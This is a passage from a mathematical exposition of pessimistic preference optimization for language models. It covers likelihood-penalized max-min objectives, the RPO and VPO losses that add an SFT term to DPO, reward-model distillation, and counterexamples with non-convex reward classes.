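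Invented data work less well with a likelihood oracle. For a single pair, adding a comparison in which the baseline's response beats the policy's pushes the policy's reward minus the baseline's as low as the reward class allows. With many pairs, though, the logistic loss pushes hardest on those where the model already rates the policy's response well above the baseline's, because its slope rises from 0.5 at a difference of 0 to 0.88 at a difference of 2. Minimizing this loss is therefore not the same as minimizing the average difference.

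| Oracle | Cost of one exact inner minimum |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | One call to find the maximum, then a check of every candidate model |
| Regression | About 20 calls, if the class is convex and the set limits squared distance |
| Planning | Cannot find the minimum; gives the best policy for each fixed reward model |
| Penalized likelihood | About 20 calls, if the class is convex |

A training run with 1,000 policy updates would then need about 20,000 calls, each comparable to training a reward model, although starting each call from the previous answer would shorten it. Using one $\eta$, fixed in advance, for every policy would reduce this to one call per update.

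## Replacing the confidence set with a likelihood penalty

Fixing one $\eta$ for every policy reduces the computation needed for planning, but it also changes the problem. A penalty counts any loss of fit against a reward model, however small, whereas a constraint treats all reward models that fit well enough equally.

Write $A_r(\pi)=V(\pi;r)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r)$ for the advantage over the baseline, as before. The lowest advantage of $\pi$ over the confidence set equals

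$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{A_r(\pi)+\lambda\big[\ell(\hat r)-\zeta-\ell(r)\big]\Big\},$$

because the inner maximum adds nothing when $r$ is in the set and is infinite when it is not. In an appendix on implementing FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues fix the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance instead of maximizing over it. The terms $\lambda\ell(\hat r)$ and $\lambda\zeta$ are then constants, so they drop out. Multiplying the rest by $\eta=1/(\lambda N)$ gives the penalized problem:

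$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\,A_r(\pi)-\frac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

The minimum is now over the whole reward class, and the slack is gone. Zhan and colleagues did not prove any results about this version, but they expected it to work because a similar relaxation had done well on D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

### The slack that a weight implies

Let $\alpha=N\eta$, which is the weight when the loss is a sum over comparisons instead of an average. In the running example, a beat b in 70 of 100 comparisons, c beat b in 3 of 4, and the baseline is "always b". For the policy "always a", the part of the penalized loss that involves a's advantage $u$ is

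$$\alpha u-70\log\sigma(u)-30\log\sigma(-u)=-(70-\alpha)\log\sigma(u)-(30+\alpha)\log\sigma(-u),$$

since $u=\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)$. The penalty therefore has exactly the same effect as relabelling $\alpha$ of a's wins as losses and fitting the reward model again. For "always c", it relabels $\alpha$ of c's wins, and c has only three.

| $\alpha$ | Lowest advantage of a | Implied slack | Lowest advantage of c | Implied slack |
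|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | −1.10 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.16 | lowest the class allows | depends on the class |

The implied slack is the maximum log-likelihood minus that of the least favourable model. At $\alpha=2$, this slack is more than 20 times as large for c as for a. At $\alpha=10$, c has too few wins to relabel, so only the limits of the reward class stop its reward from falling.

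Under a constraint with a fixed slack $\zeta$, about $\sqrt{\zeta n/2}$ of a response's $n$ comparisons can be relabelled if it won roughly half of them. At a slack of 2, that is about 10 for a and 2 for c. This number grows with the square root of the data, whereas under a penalty it is the same for every response. This is also why theorists let $\alpha$ grow like $\sqrt N$, and hence $\eta$ shrink like $1/\sqrt N$.

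Cen and colleagues write the slack as $\delta(\pi,\alpha)$ to show that it depends on both the policy and $\alpha$. They present the penalized problem as a max-min problem in which each policy has its own confidence set. For any given policy, the least favourable model is the same in both versions, but the scores differ. Apart from a constant, a policy's penalized score is its lowest advantage across the models in its own set, plus $\delta(\pi,\alpha)/\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$, "always c" scores $-1.10+1.10=0$, the same as the baseline, although its advantage could be as low as −1.10. Maximizing the penalized score gives c a probability of 13.5%, compared with 8.5% when maximizing the lowest advantage alone.

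When the reward class is convex, the penalized solution solves the constrained problem for one particular slack, even though other policies imply other slacks. Cen and colleagues prove that there is then a pair $(\tilde r,\tilde\pi)$ in which each is the best reply to the other in the penalized game. Any model that fits at least as well as $\tilde r$ must give $\tilde\pi$ at least as high an advantage, or it would have a lower penalized loss. So $\tilde r$ is the least favourable model for $\tilde\pi$ in an ordinary confidence set with slack $\ell(\hat r)-\ell(\tilde r)$. No policy does better than $\tilde\pi$ against $\tilde r$, so none has a higher worst case over that set. In the example, $\alpha=10$ gives 94% a and 6% c, the same policy as a slack of 2, and the implied slack at this solution is 2.1.

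### Reward models that the penalty skips

Without convexity, the penalty can miss the model that matters. Suppose the class contains only three reward models, which disagree about a response s and the baseline's response b:

| Reward model | Log-likelihood below the maximum | Advantage of s over b |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Z | 4 | −3 |

With a slack of 2, the set contains X and Y. Model Y is the least favourable to s, so the max-min policy is "always b".

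For the policy "always s", the penalized losses are $\alpha$ for X, $1.5-0.4\alpha$ for Y and $4-3\alpha$ for Z. Model X has the lowest loss when $\alpha$ is below 1, and Z has the lowest when it is above 1. At $\alpha=1$ they tie at 1, while Y has a loss of 1.1, so Y never has the lowest loss. The penalized policy always answers s when $\alpha\le1$ and answers s with probability $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is larger, so no finite $\alpha$ produces "always b".

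This cannot happen if the class is convex, because the class would then also contain the average of X and Z, which gives s an advantage of −1. Since the log-likelihood is concave in the reward, the average's log-likelihood would be at most 2 below the maximum, so the average would belong to the set. It would be less favourable than Y, so Y would no longer determine the answer.

### A guarantee without duality

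The penalized problem can still have a guarantee of its own, whether or not it matches any constrained problem. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues prove one for general reward classes. Their version also subtracts a KL penalty from the advantage. With $K(\pi)$ for the average KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy, the output $\hat\pi$ solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\big[A_r(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)\big]-\frac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

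They assume that the true reward is in the class and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $M$ be the covering number of the class, meaning the number of functions needed to approximate every reward model in it to within $1/(6(1+e^{R_{\max}})N)$ on every response. Their Theorem 5.3 sets

$$\eta=\frac{1}{(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2}\sqrt{\frac{24\log(M/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \beta=\frac1{\sqrt N},$$

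and states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any target policy with coverage coefficient $C$,

$$V(\pi_{\rm tar};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)}+4K(\pi_{\rm tar})}{4\sqrt N}.$$

This is a single-policy guarantee because $C$ concerns only the target and the baseline. It bounds the loss in true reward, excluding the KL penalty.

The proof is easiest to follow for a finite class of $M$ models. Subtracting the true reward's loss, which does not depend on the policy, gives each policy the score

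$$S(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{A_r(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)+\frac{\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)}{\eta N}\Big\}.$$

The true reward is one of the candidates in this minimum, and for it the last term is zero. Therefore $S(\hat\pi)\le A_{r^*}(\hat\pi)-\beta K(\hat\pi)$. The output has the highest score, so $S(\hat\pi)\ge S(\pi_{\rm tar})$. Combining the two inequalities and dropping $-\beta K(\hat\pi)$, which is never positive, shows that the loss is at most

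$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{A_{r^*}(\pi_{\rm tar})-A_r(\pi_{\rm tar})+\frac{\ell(r)-\ell(r^*)}{\eta N}\Big\}+\beta K(\pi_{\rm tar}).$$

As in the constrained proof, the output has dropped out.

Next, the likelihood limits how wrong a damaging reward model can be. Let $\Delta_r$ be the root-mean-square error of $r$ in reward differences over the compared pairs. The Hellinger argument from the section on confidence sets gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $r$ in the class,

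$$\frac{\ell(r)-\ell(r^*)}{N}\le-\frac{\Delta_r^2}{\kappa^2}+\frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

By the definition of $C$, the model $r$ can underestimate the target's advantage by at most $C\Delta_r$. A larger error does more damage, but its cost in fit grows with the square of the error. Completing the square shows that

$$C\Delta_r-\frac{\Delta_r^2}{\eta\kappa^2}\le\frac{C^2\kappa^2\eta}{4}$$

for every possible $\Delta_r$, and the loss is therefore at most

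$$\frac{C^2\kappa^2\eta}{4}+\frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{\eta N}+\beta K(\pi_{\rm tar}).$$

This argument does not use a confidence set. It also does not exchange the maximum and the minimum or average two reward models, so it holds for the class of X, Y and Z as well as for a convex class.

Liu and colleagues' constants differ slightly. Their extension to infinite classes changes some of them, and their appendix omits a factor of two when it converts Hellinger distances into win probabilities. The appendix also prints $\eta$ without the factor $1/(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2$, but the stated form of the bound follows from the theorem's value, which includes it. None of these differences affects the rate.

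### The reward range and the KL term

The factor $(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2$ grows like $e^{2R_{\max}}$, while the $\kappa$ in the constrained bound grows like $e^{R_{\max}}$. The difference arises because Liu and colleagues bound $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$ separately in the logistic function's slope, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. That makes the bound on the slope loose, since $\sigma(z)$ and $1-\sigma(z)$ cannot both be small. Using the exact minimum slope replaces $(1+e^{R_{\max}})^2$ with $\kappa$ in both the weight and the bound.

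This makes a large difference. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, there are 100,000 comparisons, $C=1$ and $\log(M/\delta)=10$, which corresponds to a class of about 1,100 models at $\delta=0.05$. Without the KL term, the published bound is about 270, although no policy can lose more than 5. Using $\kappa$ reduces it to about 1.8. The prescribed weights differ by a similar factor. The published $\eta$ is about $2\times10^{-6}$, which amounts to relabelling a fifth of one comparison, so the policy would be almost greedy. With $\kappa$, the weight amounts to relabelling about 33 comparisons. Even this weight is a poor guide to what to use in practice, because real reward classes are far larger.

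The KL term $\beta K(\pi_{\rm tar})$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, but $K(\pi_{\rm tar})$ can be large. For a target that always gives the same response $y$ to a prompt, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x))$. If that response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 37% under the reference policy, the divergence is 100. With 10,000 comparisons, $\beta$ is 0.01, so the term adds 1 to the bound. The proof also works with $\beta=0$, which removes the term. Liu and colleagues include the KL penalty because they need it later to turn the game into a single training loss.

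The guarantee covers prompts from the training distribution. Liu and colleagues show that, if the target is optimal on every prompt, the loss under a different prompt distribution grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio between the new and old prompt probabilities. To check that this ratio is reasonable for two benchmarks, they plot the first two principal components of prompt embeddings, where the benchmark prompts roughly overlap with the training prompts. But overlap in two dimensions does not bound the ratio over all possible prompts.

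### The cost of a weight chosen without knowing the coverage

The constrained bound is proportional to $C$, whereas Theorem 5.3 contains $C^2+1$. Minimizing the first two terms of the proof's bound over $\eta$ shows where the difference comes from. The best weight and the resulting bound are

$$\eta^\star=\frac1{C\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(M/\delta)}{N}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

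With the best weight, the penalty therefore recovers the constrained bound's dependence on $C$, $\kappa$ and $N$. But this weight depends on $C$, which in turn depends on the unknown true reward and on the target. If one sets $C=1$ in the formula for $\eta^\star$, the bound becomes

$$\frac{(C^2+1)\,\kappa}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This is $(C+1/C)/2$ times the best bound. In the running example, the target "always a" has $C=5.2$ against the baseline "always c", so the factor is 2.7. For $C=10$ it is about 5. The rate in $N$ is unchanged, but for a poorly covered target the missing knowledge makes the bound larger by a factor of about $C/2$. The constrained method avoids this increase because its slack depends only on the class size and $\delta$.

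The extra factor is a real weakness of a fixed weight. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 comparisons, but only 100 are between s and the baseline's response b, and s won 80 of those. The other comparisons show that the remaining responses are much worse than b. If the class allows an error on s without any error on the others, $C$ is 10 for "always s". With $\eta=1/\sqrt N=0.01$, the penalty allows up to 100 wins to be relabelled, as many as there are comparisons between s and b. A policy that answers s with probability $p$ has $100p$ of them relabelled, so raising $p$ helps only until s's win rate falls to 50%, at $p=0.3$. If the true advantage of s equals its estimate of 1.39, the policy with $p=0.3$ loses 0.97 relative to always answering s.

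A confidence set with a slack of 5 avoids the loss. A model that rates s and b equally has a log-likelihood 19 below the maximum, so the set excludes it and the max-min policy is "always s". The penalty also gives "always s" if $\eta$ is ten times smaller, because it then relabels only 10 wins. But a small weight offers little protection in other cases. In the running example, any $\alpha$ of 0.2 or less gives the greedy choice, "always c".

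The linear dependence on $C$ is the best possible in general. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any $G>1$ and large enough $N$, every method loses at least a constant times $\sqrt{(G-1)/N}$ in some problem where no response is more than $G$ times as likely under the target as in the data. In such problems, $C$ is at most $\sqrt G$ when the baseline is one of the two distributions that produced the comparisons. The constrained bound therefore nearly matches this limit, but the penalized bound with a fixed weight grows like $G$.

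The penalty also weakens the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline. The constrained policy does at least as well as the baseline whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. The penalized policy with $\beta=0$ can fall below the baseline by up to $\log(M/\delta)/(\eta N)$, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$ at the usual weight. A larger $\eta$ reduces this shortfall but tends to keep the policy closer to the baseline.

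Cen and colleagues prove a $1/\sqrt N$ rate for linear rewards with $\alpha=\sqrt N$, but their guarantee is weaker in that it needs the data to cover the learned policy as well as the optimal one. This is because their bound contains the feature difference between the learned policy and the baseline, measured by the inverse data covariance, and the square of this quantity. They ensure this coverage with a bound that depends on the least covered feature direction, which gives up much of the benefit of pessimism.

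### The game that remains

Theorem 5.3 concerns the policy that solves the penalized problem in max-min order, but it gives no method for finding that policy. The penalty removes the search for the right multiplier, but the inner minimization is otherwise no easier. The maximum cut argument from the previous section still applies, because the likelihood penalty is a constant in that construction.

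Approximate solutions weaken the guarantee. If the inner search ends with a penalized loss that is too high by $\xi$, it overstates the policy's score by $\xi/\eta$, and the bound on the final loss can grow by the same amount. With 10,000 comparisons and $\eta=0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the penalized loss can reduce the reward by 0.1. The error must shrink like $1/N$ to keep the $1/\sqrt N$ rate. A practical algorithm also has to account for imperfect policy updates, so *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds estimation, optimization and policy-update errors separately.

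## Turning the penalized game into a single training loss

In the penalized problem, the least favourable reward model changes whenever the policy does. Two papers from May 2024 replace this game with a single loss that developers can minimize as they would DPO's. Liu and colleagues call their method regularized preference optimization (RPO) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, and Cen and colleagues call theirs value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). For a fixed dataset, the two derivations differ only in notation.

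### The derivation

The starting point is the penalized problem with a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\big[A_r(\pi)-\beta K(\pi)\big]-\frac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

First, exchange the maximum and the minimum. The policy now responds to a fixed reward model $r$, and the best response is the policy $\pi_r$ from the first section, whose value including the KL penalty is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The problem becomes

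$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)\big]-\frac1N\,\ell(r)\Big\}.$$

Next, write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z_r$, as DPO does. The normalizer cancels inside the brackets:

$$\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

It also cancels in the likelihood, which depends only on reward differences and turns into the DPO loss. The term with $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is a constant, so dropping it leaves

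$$\mathcal L_{\rm RPO}(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The new term is an SFT loss, which raises the probability of the baseline's responses. Without the baseline in the objective, $\log Z_r(x)$ would remain, and computing it requires summing over all possible responses. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the SFT term adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes their log-probabilities.

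Apart from a constant, the SFT term is $\eta$ times the largest advantage over the baseline that any policy could have under the reward model, after subtracting the KL penalty. So among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, minimizing the loss favours the one that allows the least improvement over the baseline.

### When the exchange is valid

The min-max value is never below the max-min value, but it can be above it. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. The policies cause no difficulty, because they form a convex set and the objective $\phi(\pi,r)$ in braces is concave in $\pi$. The reward class has to be compact, and the objective has to be convex-like on it. This means that for any two reward models $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the class and any $t$ between 0 and 1, the class contains an $r_3$ with

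$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\le t\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-t)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

If the reward class is convex, the weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ serves as $r_3$. Linear rewards with a compact convex set of weights therefore meet this condition. Neural networks of a fixed architecture generally don't, and for them the loss can lead to the wrong policy.

The two problems must have the same optimal policy as well as equal values, and the KL penalty ensures this. In the running example, with the baseline "always b", $\alpha=10$ and no KL penalty, the reward model that solves the min-max problem gives both a and c an advantage of 0.43. Every mixture of a and c is optimal for that model, including "always c", but the max-min policy is 94% a and 6% c. With a KL penalty, each reward model has only one optimal policy. The max-min policy must be optimal for the min-max reward model,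 so it is that model's only optimal policy.

Cen and colleagues prove the same equivalence with a saddle-point lemma, which establishes the pair of best replies $(\tilde r,\tilde\pi)$ mentioned in the previous section. They define $\tilde r$ as a solution of the min-max problem and $\tilde\pi$ as the optimal policy for $\tilde r$, so they only need to prove that $\tilde r$ is the least favourable model for $\tilde\pi$. By Danskin's theorem, the derivative of the inner maximum at $\tilde r$ equals the derivative of the objective with the policy held at $\tilde\pi$. Since $\tilde r$ minimizes the inner maximum, no small change to it can lower the objective for $\tilde\pi$, and convexity extends this to large changes. The lemma doesn't require a compact class, but it assumes that a minimizing $\tilde r$ exists.

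### Calibration and the choice of SFT target

VPO has no explicit baseline. It removes the arbitrary shift in the reward by requiring

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}[r(x,y)]=0$$

for a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\rm cal}$. This excludes no preferences, because adding a constant to any reward model makes it satisfy the condition. As explained earlier, fixing the zero point in this way amounts to using $\pi_{\rm cal}$ as the baseline. The derivation above therefore applies, and the calibration policy becomes the SFT target. (With the opposite sign, the SFT term moves the policy away from $\pi_{\rm cal}$, which VPO uses for exploration.)

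The effect of the target is easiest to see with a single prompt whose responses each have their own reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\rm base}(y)+\frac1\alpha\sum_{i=1}^N\big[1-P_r(y_i^w\succ y_i^l)\big]\big(\mathbf 1[y=y_i^w]-\mathbf 1[y=y_i^l]\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The solution starts from the SFT target and moves probability from losers to winners, with more weight on outcomes that the reward model considers unlikely. A response that nobody compared keeps exactly the probability it has under the target.

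In the running example, suppose that the reference policy gives each response probability $1/3$, that $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=10$, and that the SFT target is "always b".

| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.5% | under 0.01% | 92.5% |
| DPO plus SFT on b | 91% | 1% | 8% |

The SFT term imitates b, but the resulting policy almost always answers a. To make b more likely, the loss must lower the implied advantages of a and c. The advantage of c, which rests on only four comparisons, falls from 1.10 to 0.20, while that of a falls from 0.85 to 0.44. The SFT term thus penalizes the poorly tested response c most, although it contains no estimate of uncertainty.

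### An unseen response

In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the reference probabilities of responses A, B and C are 45%, 45% and 10%. A won the only comparison, against B, and the DPO loss does not determine how much probability goes to C, the worst response. If the SFT target is the preferred response, RPO adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(A)$ to the DPO loss, and for any positive $\eta$ the combined loss is minimized only at $\pi(A)=1$.

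| SFT target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | any positive share | 0% | the remainder |
| Preferred response | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference policy, with $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ | 87% | 3% | 10% |

Either target stops the policy from freely moving probability to C, but C keeps its original 10% if the target is the reference policy. If the target is the preferred response, the implied advantage of A is infinite, so the minimum lies outside any compact reward class. This has little effect here because limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 would still give A 99.99% of the probability at $\beta=0.1$.

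The same freedom exists with more than three responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when each response has its own parameter and no response appears in two comparisons, a policy minimizes the DPO loss if and only if it gives no probability to rejected responses and some probability, however small, to every preferred one. Changing $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimize the loss.

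These results show what the DPO loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. If A, B and C had separate parameters, gradient descent from the reference policy would lower C's probability. The problem arises when responses share parameters, as they do in a language model. Fisch and colleagues demonstrate this with a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of a response independently from one distribution.

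Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and people preferred "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely. The probability of "the cat sat" first rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, but then falls towards zero as "cat" takes probability from the other words. When "cat" is 100 times as likely as "the", the model writes "cat cat cat" 94% of the time, even though nobody compared that response with anything. With an SFT term on the preferred response, the loss is lowest when "the", "cat" and "sat" each have a probability of one third. The preferred response then has a probability of 3.7%, the highest this model can give it.

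### How the SFT term changes the gradient

For one comparison, let $g$ be the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the wrong outcome. With the preferred response as the SFT target, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\Big[(g+\eta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y^w\mid x)-g\,\nabla\log\pi(y^l\mid x)\Big].$$

Without $\eta$, the two gradients have equal weight, and changing $\beta$ only changes the length of the step. Liu and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ controls the size of the gradient while $\eta$ changes its direction. This is exact for a single comparison. Across a dataset, $\beta$ also changes how much each comparison counts, but the DPO gradient is still a combination of the same gradient differences. The SFT term adds a direction that depends only on the preferred response.

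For a small step, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to

$$(g+\eta)\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y^w)\|^2-g\,\nabla\log\pi(y^w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y^l).$$

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the version without $\eta$. That version is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer. The preferred response then becomes less likely, although the step raises its probability relative to the rejected one. To prevent this, $\eta$ must exceed

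$$g\left(\frac{\nabla\log\pi(y^w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y^l)}{\|\nabla\log\pi(y^w)\|^2}-1\right).$$

In the bag-of-words example, this threshold is 0.17 when "cat" is ten times as likely as "the" and $\beta=0.1$. A smaller $\eta$ leaves the minimum unchanged, but the preferred response keeps losing probability until $g$ has fallen far enough.

Developers were adding SFT terms before the max-min derivation existed, because DPO can make preferred answers less likely. Cen and colleagues cite DPO-Positive, which adds a regularization term for this reason. VPO gives a similar objective when the calibration policy is the distribution of preferred answers.

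In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems. They sampled 30 solutions per problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and added to the DPO loss an SFT loss on the correct solution, divided by the solution's length. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% for DPO alone and 65.2% for SFT alone on the correct solutions. Running SFT before DPO reached only 60.3%, so the SFT term has to be present during preference training. The log-probability of correct solutions fell under DPO alone but rose when the SFT term was added.

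With their settings, the weight on a 200-token solution corresponds to $\eta=0.05$. Dividing by length also gives shorter solutions more weight, which is not part of the derivation. An answer key determined the winners rather than noisy human judgements, so the result is better evidence for the effect on the gradient than for pessimism about an uncertain reward.

However, a falling log-probability is not always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) adds the same kind of term to a modified DPO loss to stabilize repeated rounds of training, but reports that the modified loss alone kept improving while the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to set up the combination in two lines in TRL, a software library for training language models, with equal weights on the two losses.

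### How much VPO's theorem guarantees

Cen and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers linear rewards with feature vectors of length at most 1. It assumes that both the true weights and the learned weights have length at most $B$, although nothing in the loss enforces this for the learned ones. With $\alpha=\sqrt N$, and with $\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the KL penalty, the loss in KL-penalized value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

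$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(C_1\,\big\|\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\phi\big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+I/N)^{-1}}+C_2\Big),$$

$$C_1=e^{B}\big(\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}+\kappa_{\mathcal D}\big)+B,\qquad C_2=e^{B}\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2+B\kappa_{\mathcal D}+1.$$

The norm measures coverage of the optimal policy. The need to cover the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ as well, mentioned in the previous section, comes from

$$\kappa_{\mathcal D}=\big\|\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}\phi-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm cal}}\phi\big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+I/N)^{-1}},$$

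which appears in both constants. (It is unrelated to the conversion factor $\kappa$.) Nobody knows $\tilde\pi$ before training, so Cen and colleagues bound $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ by $4/(\lambda_{\min}+1/N)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance.

In the running example, the policy that puts 91% on a and 8% on c has $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ of about 1, because it mostly chooses the well-tested response. The eigenvalue bound is 83, because c was compared only four times, and $C_2$ contains the square of that bound, about 6,900. If nobody had compared c, $\lambda_{\min}$ would be zero and the bound would be $4N$, so the guarantee would get worse with more data.

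Even ideal data doesn't help much when there are many features. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ add up to at most 4, so with $d$ features the bound on $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ is at least about $d$. With 4,096 features, the bound on $C_2/\sqrt N$ would fall to 1 only after more than $10^{14}$ comparisons, even without the factor $e^B$. The definition of $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ directly gives the tighter bound $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}+1/N}$, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 17 million. With either bound, the theorem is much weaker than a single-policy guarantee.

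The shortfall comes from the proof, though, not from the loss. The proof has to bound how much $\tilde r$ overrates the learned policy. Let $J(r,\pi)$ be the KL-penalized value, and let $\hat r$ be the maximum-likelihood reward. The saddle-point lemma implies

$$J(\tilde r,\tilde\pi)-J(r^*,\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\ell(\tilde r)-\ell(r^*)}{\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r^*)}{\alpha}.$$

The argument for confidence sets already bounds the right-hand side without reference to any policy. The proof in Cen and colleagues' appendix has the difference in log-likelihoods with the opposite sign, so it has to bound how much worse $\tilde r$ fits than $\hat r$, which introduces the $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2$ term. Correcting the sign removes that term. Completing the square, as in the proof of Theorem 5.3 in the previous section, also removes the remaining $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ in $C_1$.

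Liu and colleagues reach a single-policy guarantee more directly. In a compact, convex-like class, the policy that solves the min-max problem also solves the max-min problem, so Theorem 5.3 applies to it. This also covers VPO's loss if one restricts the weights to a bounded set.

### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues keep a separate reward model but avoid reinforcement learning. Their distillation loss trains the policy so that its implied reward differences match those of a given reward model $r$:

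$$\mathcal L_{\rm distill}(r,\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The pairs need no human labels, and the reward model can be larger than the policy because it scores each pair only once, before training. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the minimizer is the optimal policy $\pi_r$. The target differences are finite, so a rejected response doesn't end up with zero probability, whereas under DPO it can.

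To allow for errors in any one reward model, they use a family $\mathcal S$ of them and maximize the worst-case advantage over the reference policy, minus the KL penalty. After exchanging the maximum and the minimum, the best value under a reward model $r$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi_r)$, by the same cancellation as in RPO. The least favourable model in the family is then the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference policy. In practice, they minimize

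$$\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L_{\rm distill}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

choosing the best-matching reward model separately for each small batch of examples. The minimum over $\mathcal S$ is not pessimistic on its own, since it favours whichever model the policy already matches best. The pessimism comes from the KL term, which draws the policy towards the reference. It does so even when the family has only one member. Fisch and colleagues prove that the solution is then the same as for a larger set, containing every reward model within some mean squared distance of the original.

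They also add this KL term to the ordinary DPO loss and call the result pessimistic DPO. It is RPO with the reference policy as the SFT target and $\gamma=\eta\beta$. In their summarization experiments, it did not outperform the distillation methods.

The theorem behind the distillation method has a gap. Its proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum over a family of reward models that may be finite, and a finite family with two or more distinct members isn't convex. If two models disagree about which response is better, the max-min policy can be a compromise that is optimal for neither.

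## Where the single loss fails: reward classes that are not convex

The policy that minimizes the single loss is always optimal for one reward model in the class. If the sensible policy is a compromise between two reward models, and the class doesn't contain their average, minimizing the loss can't produce that policy. Huang and colleagues use this in a counterexample (Proposition A.1 in their appendix) where DPO with an SFT term does badly on data that are good enough for the max-min policy to do well.

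### Two reward models that the data cannot separate

Two prompts are equally likely. Each has four responses: a safe one $s$, two gambles $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a filler $f$. The class contains only two reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the true reward is $r_1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward at prompt 1 (both models) | $r_1$ at prompt 2 | $r_2$ at prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | $1/2$ | $\zeta$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
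| $g_1$ | $1/(2N)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $g_2$ | $1/(2N)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f$ | $(N-2)/(2N)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number $\zeta=\log 2/(2\log N)$ is small, about 0.075 for $N=100$. Each of the $N$ comparisons is between two independent draws from the reference policy, which is also the baseline.

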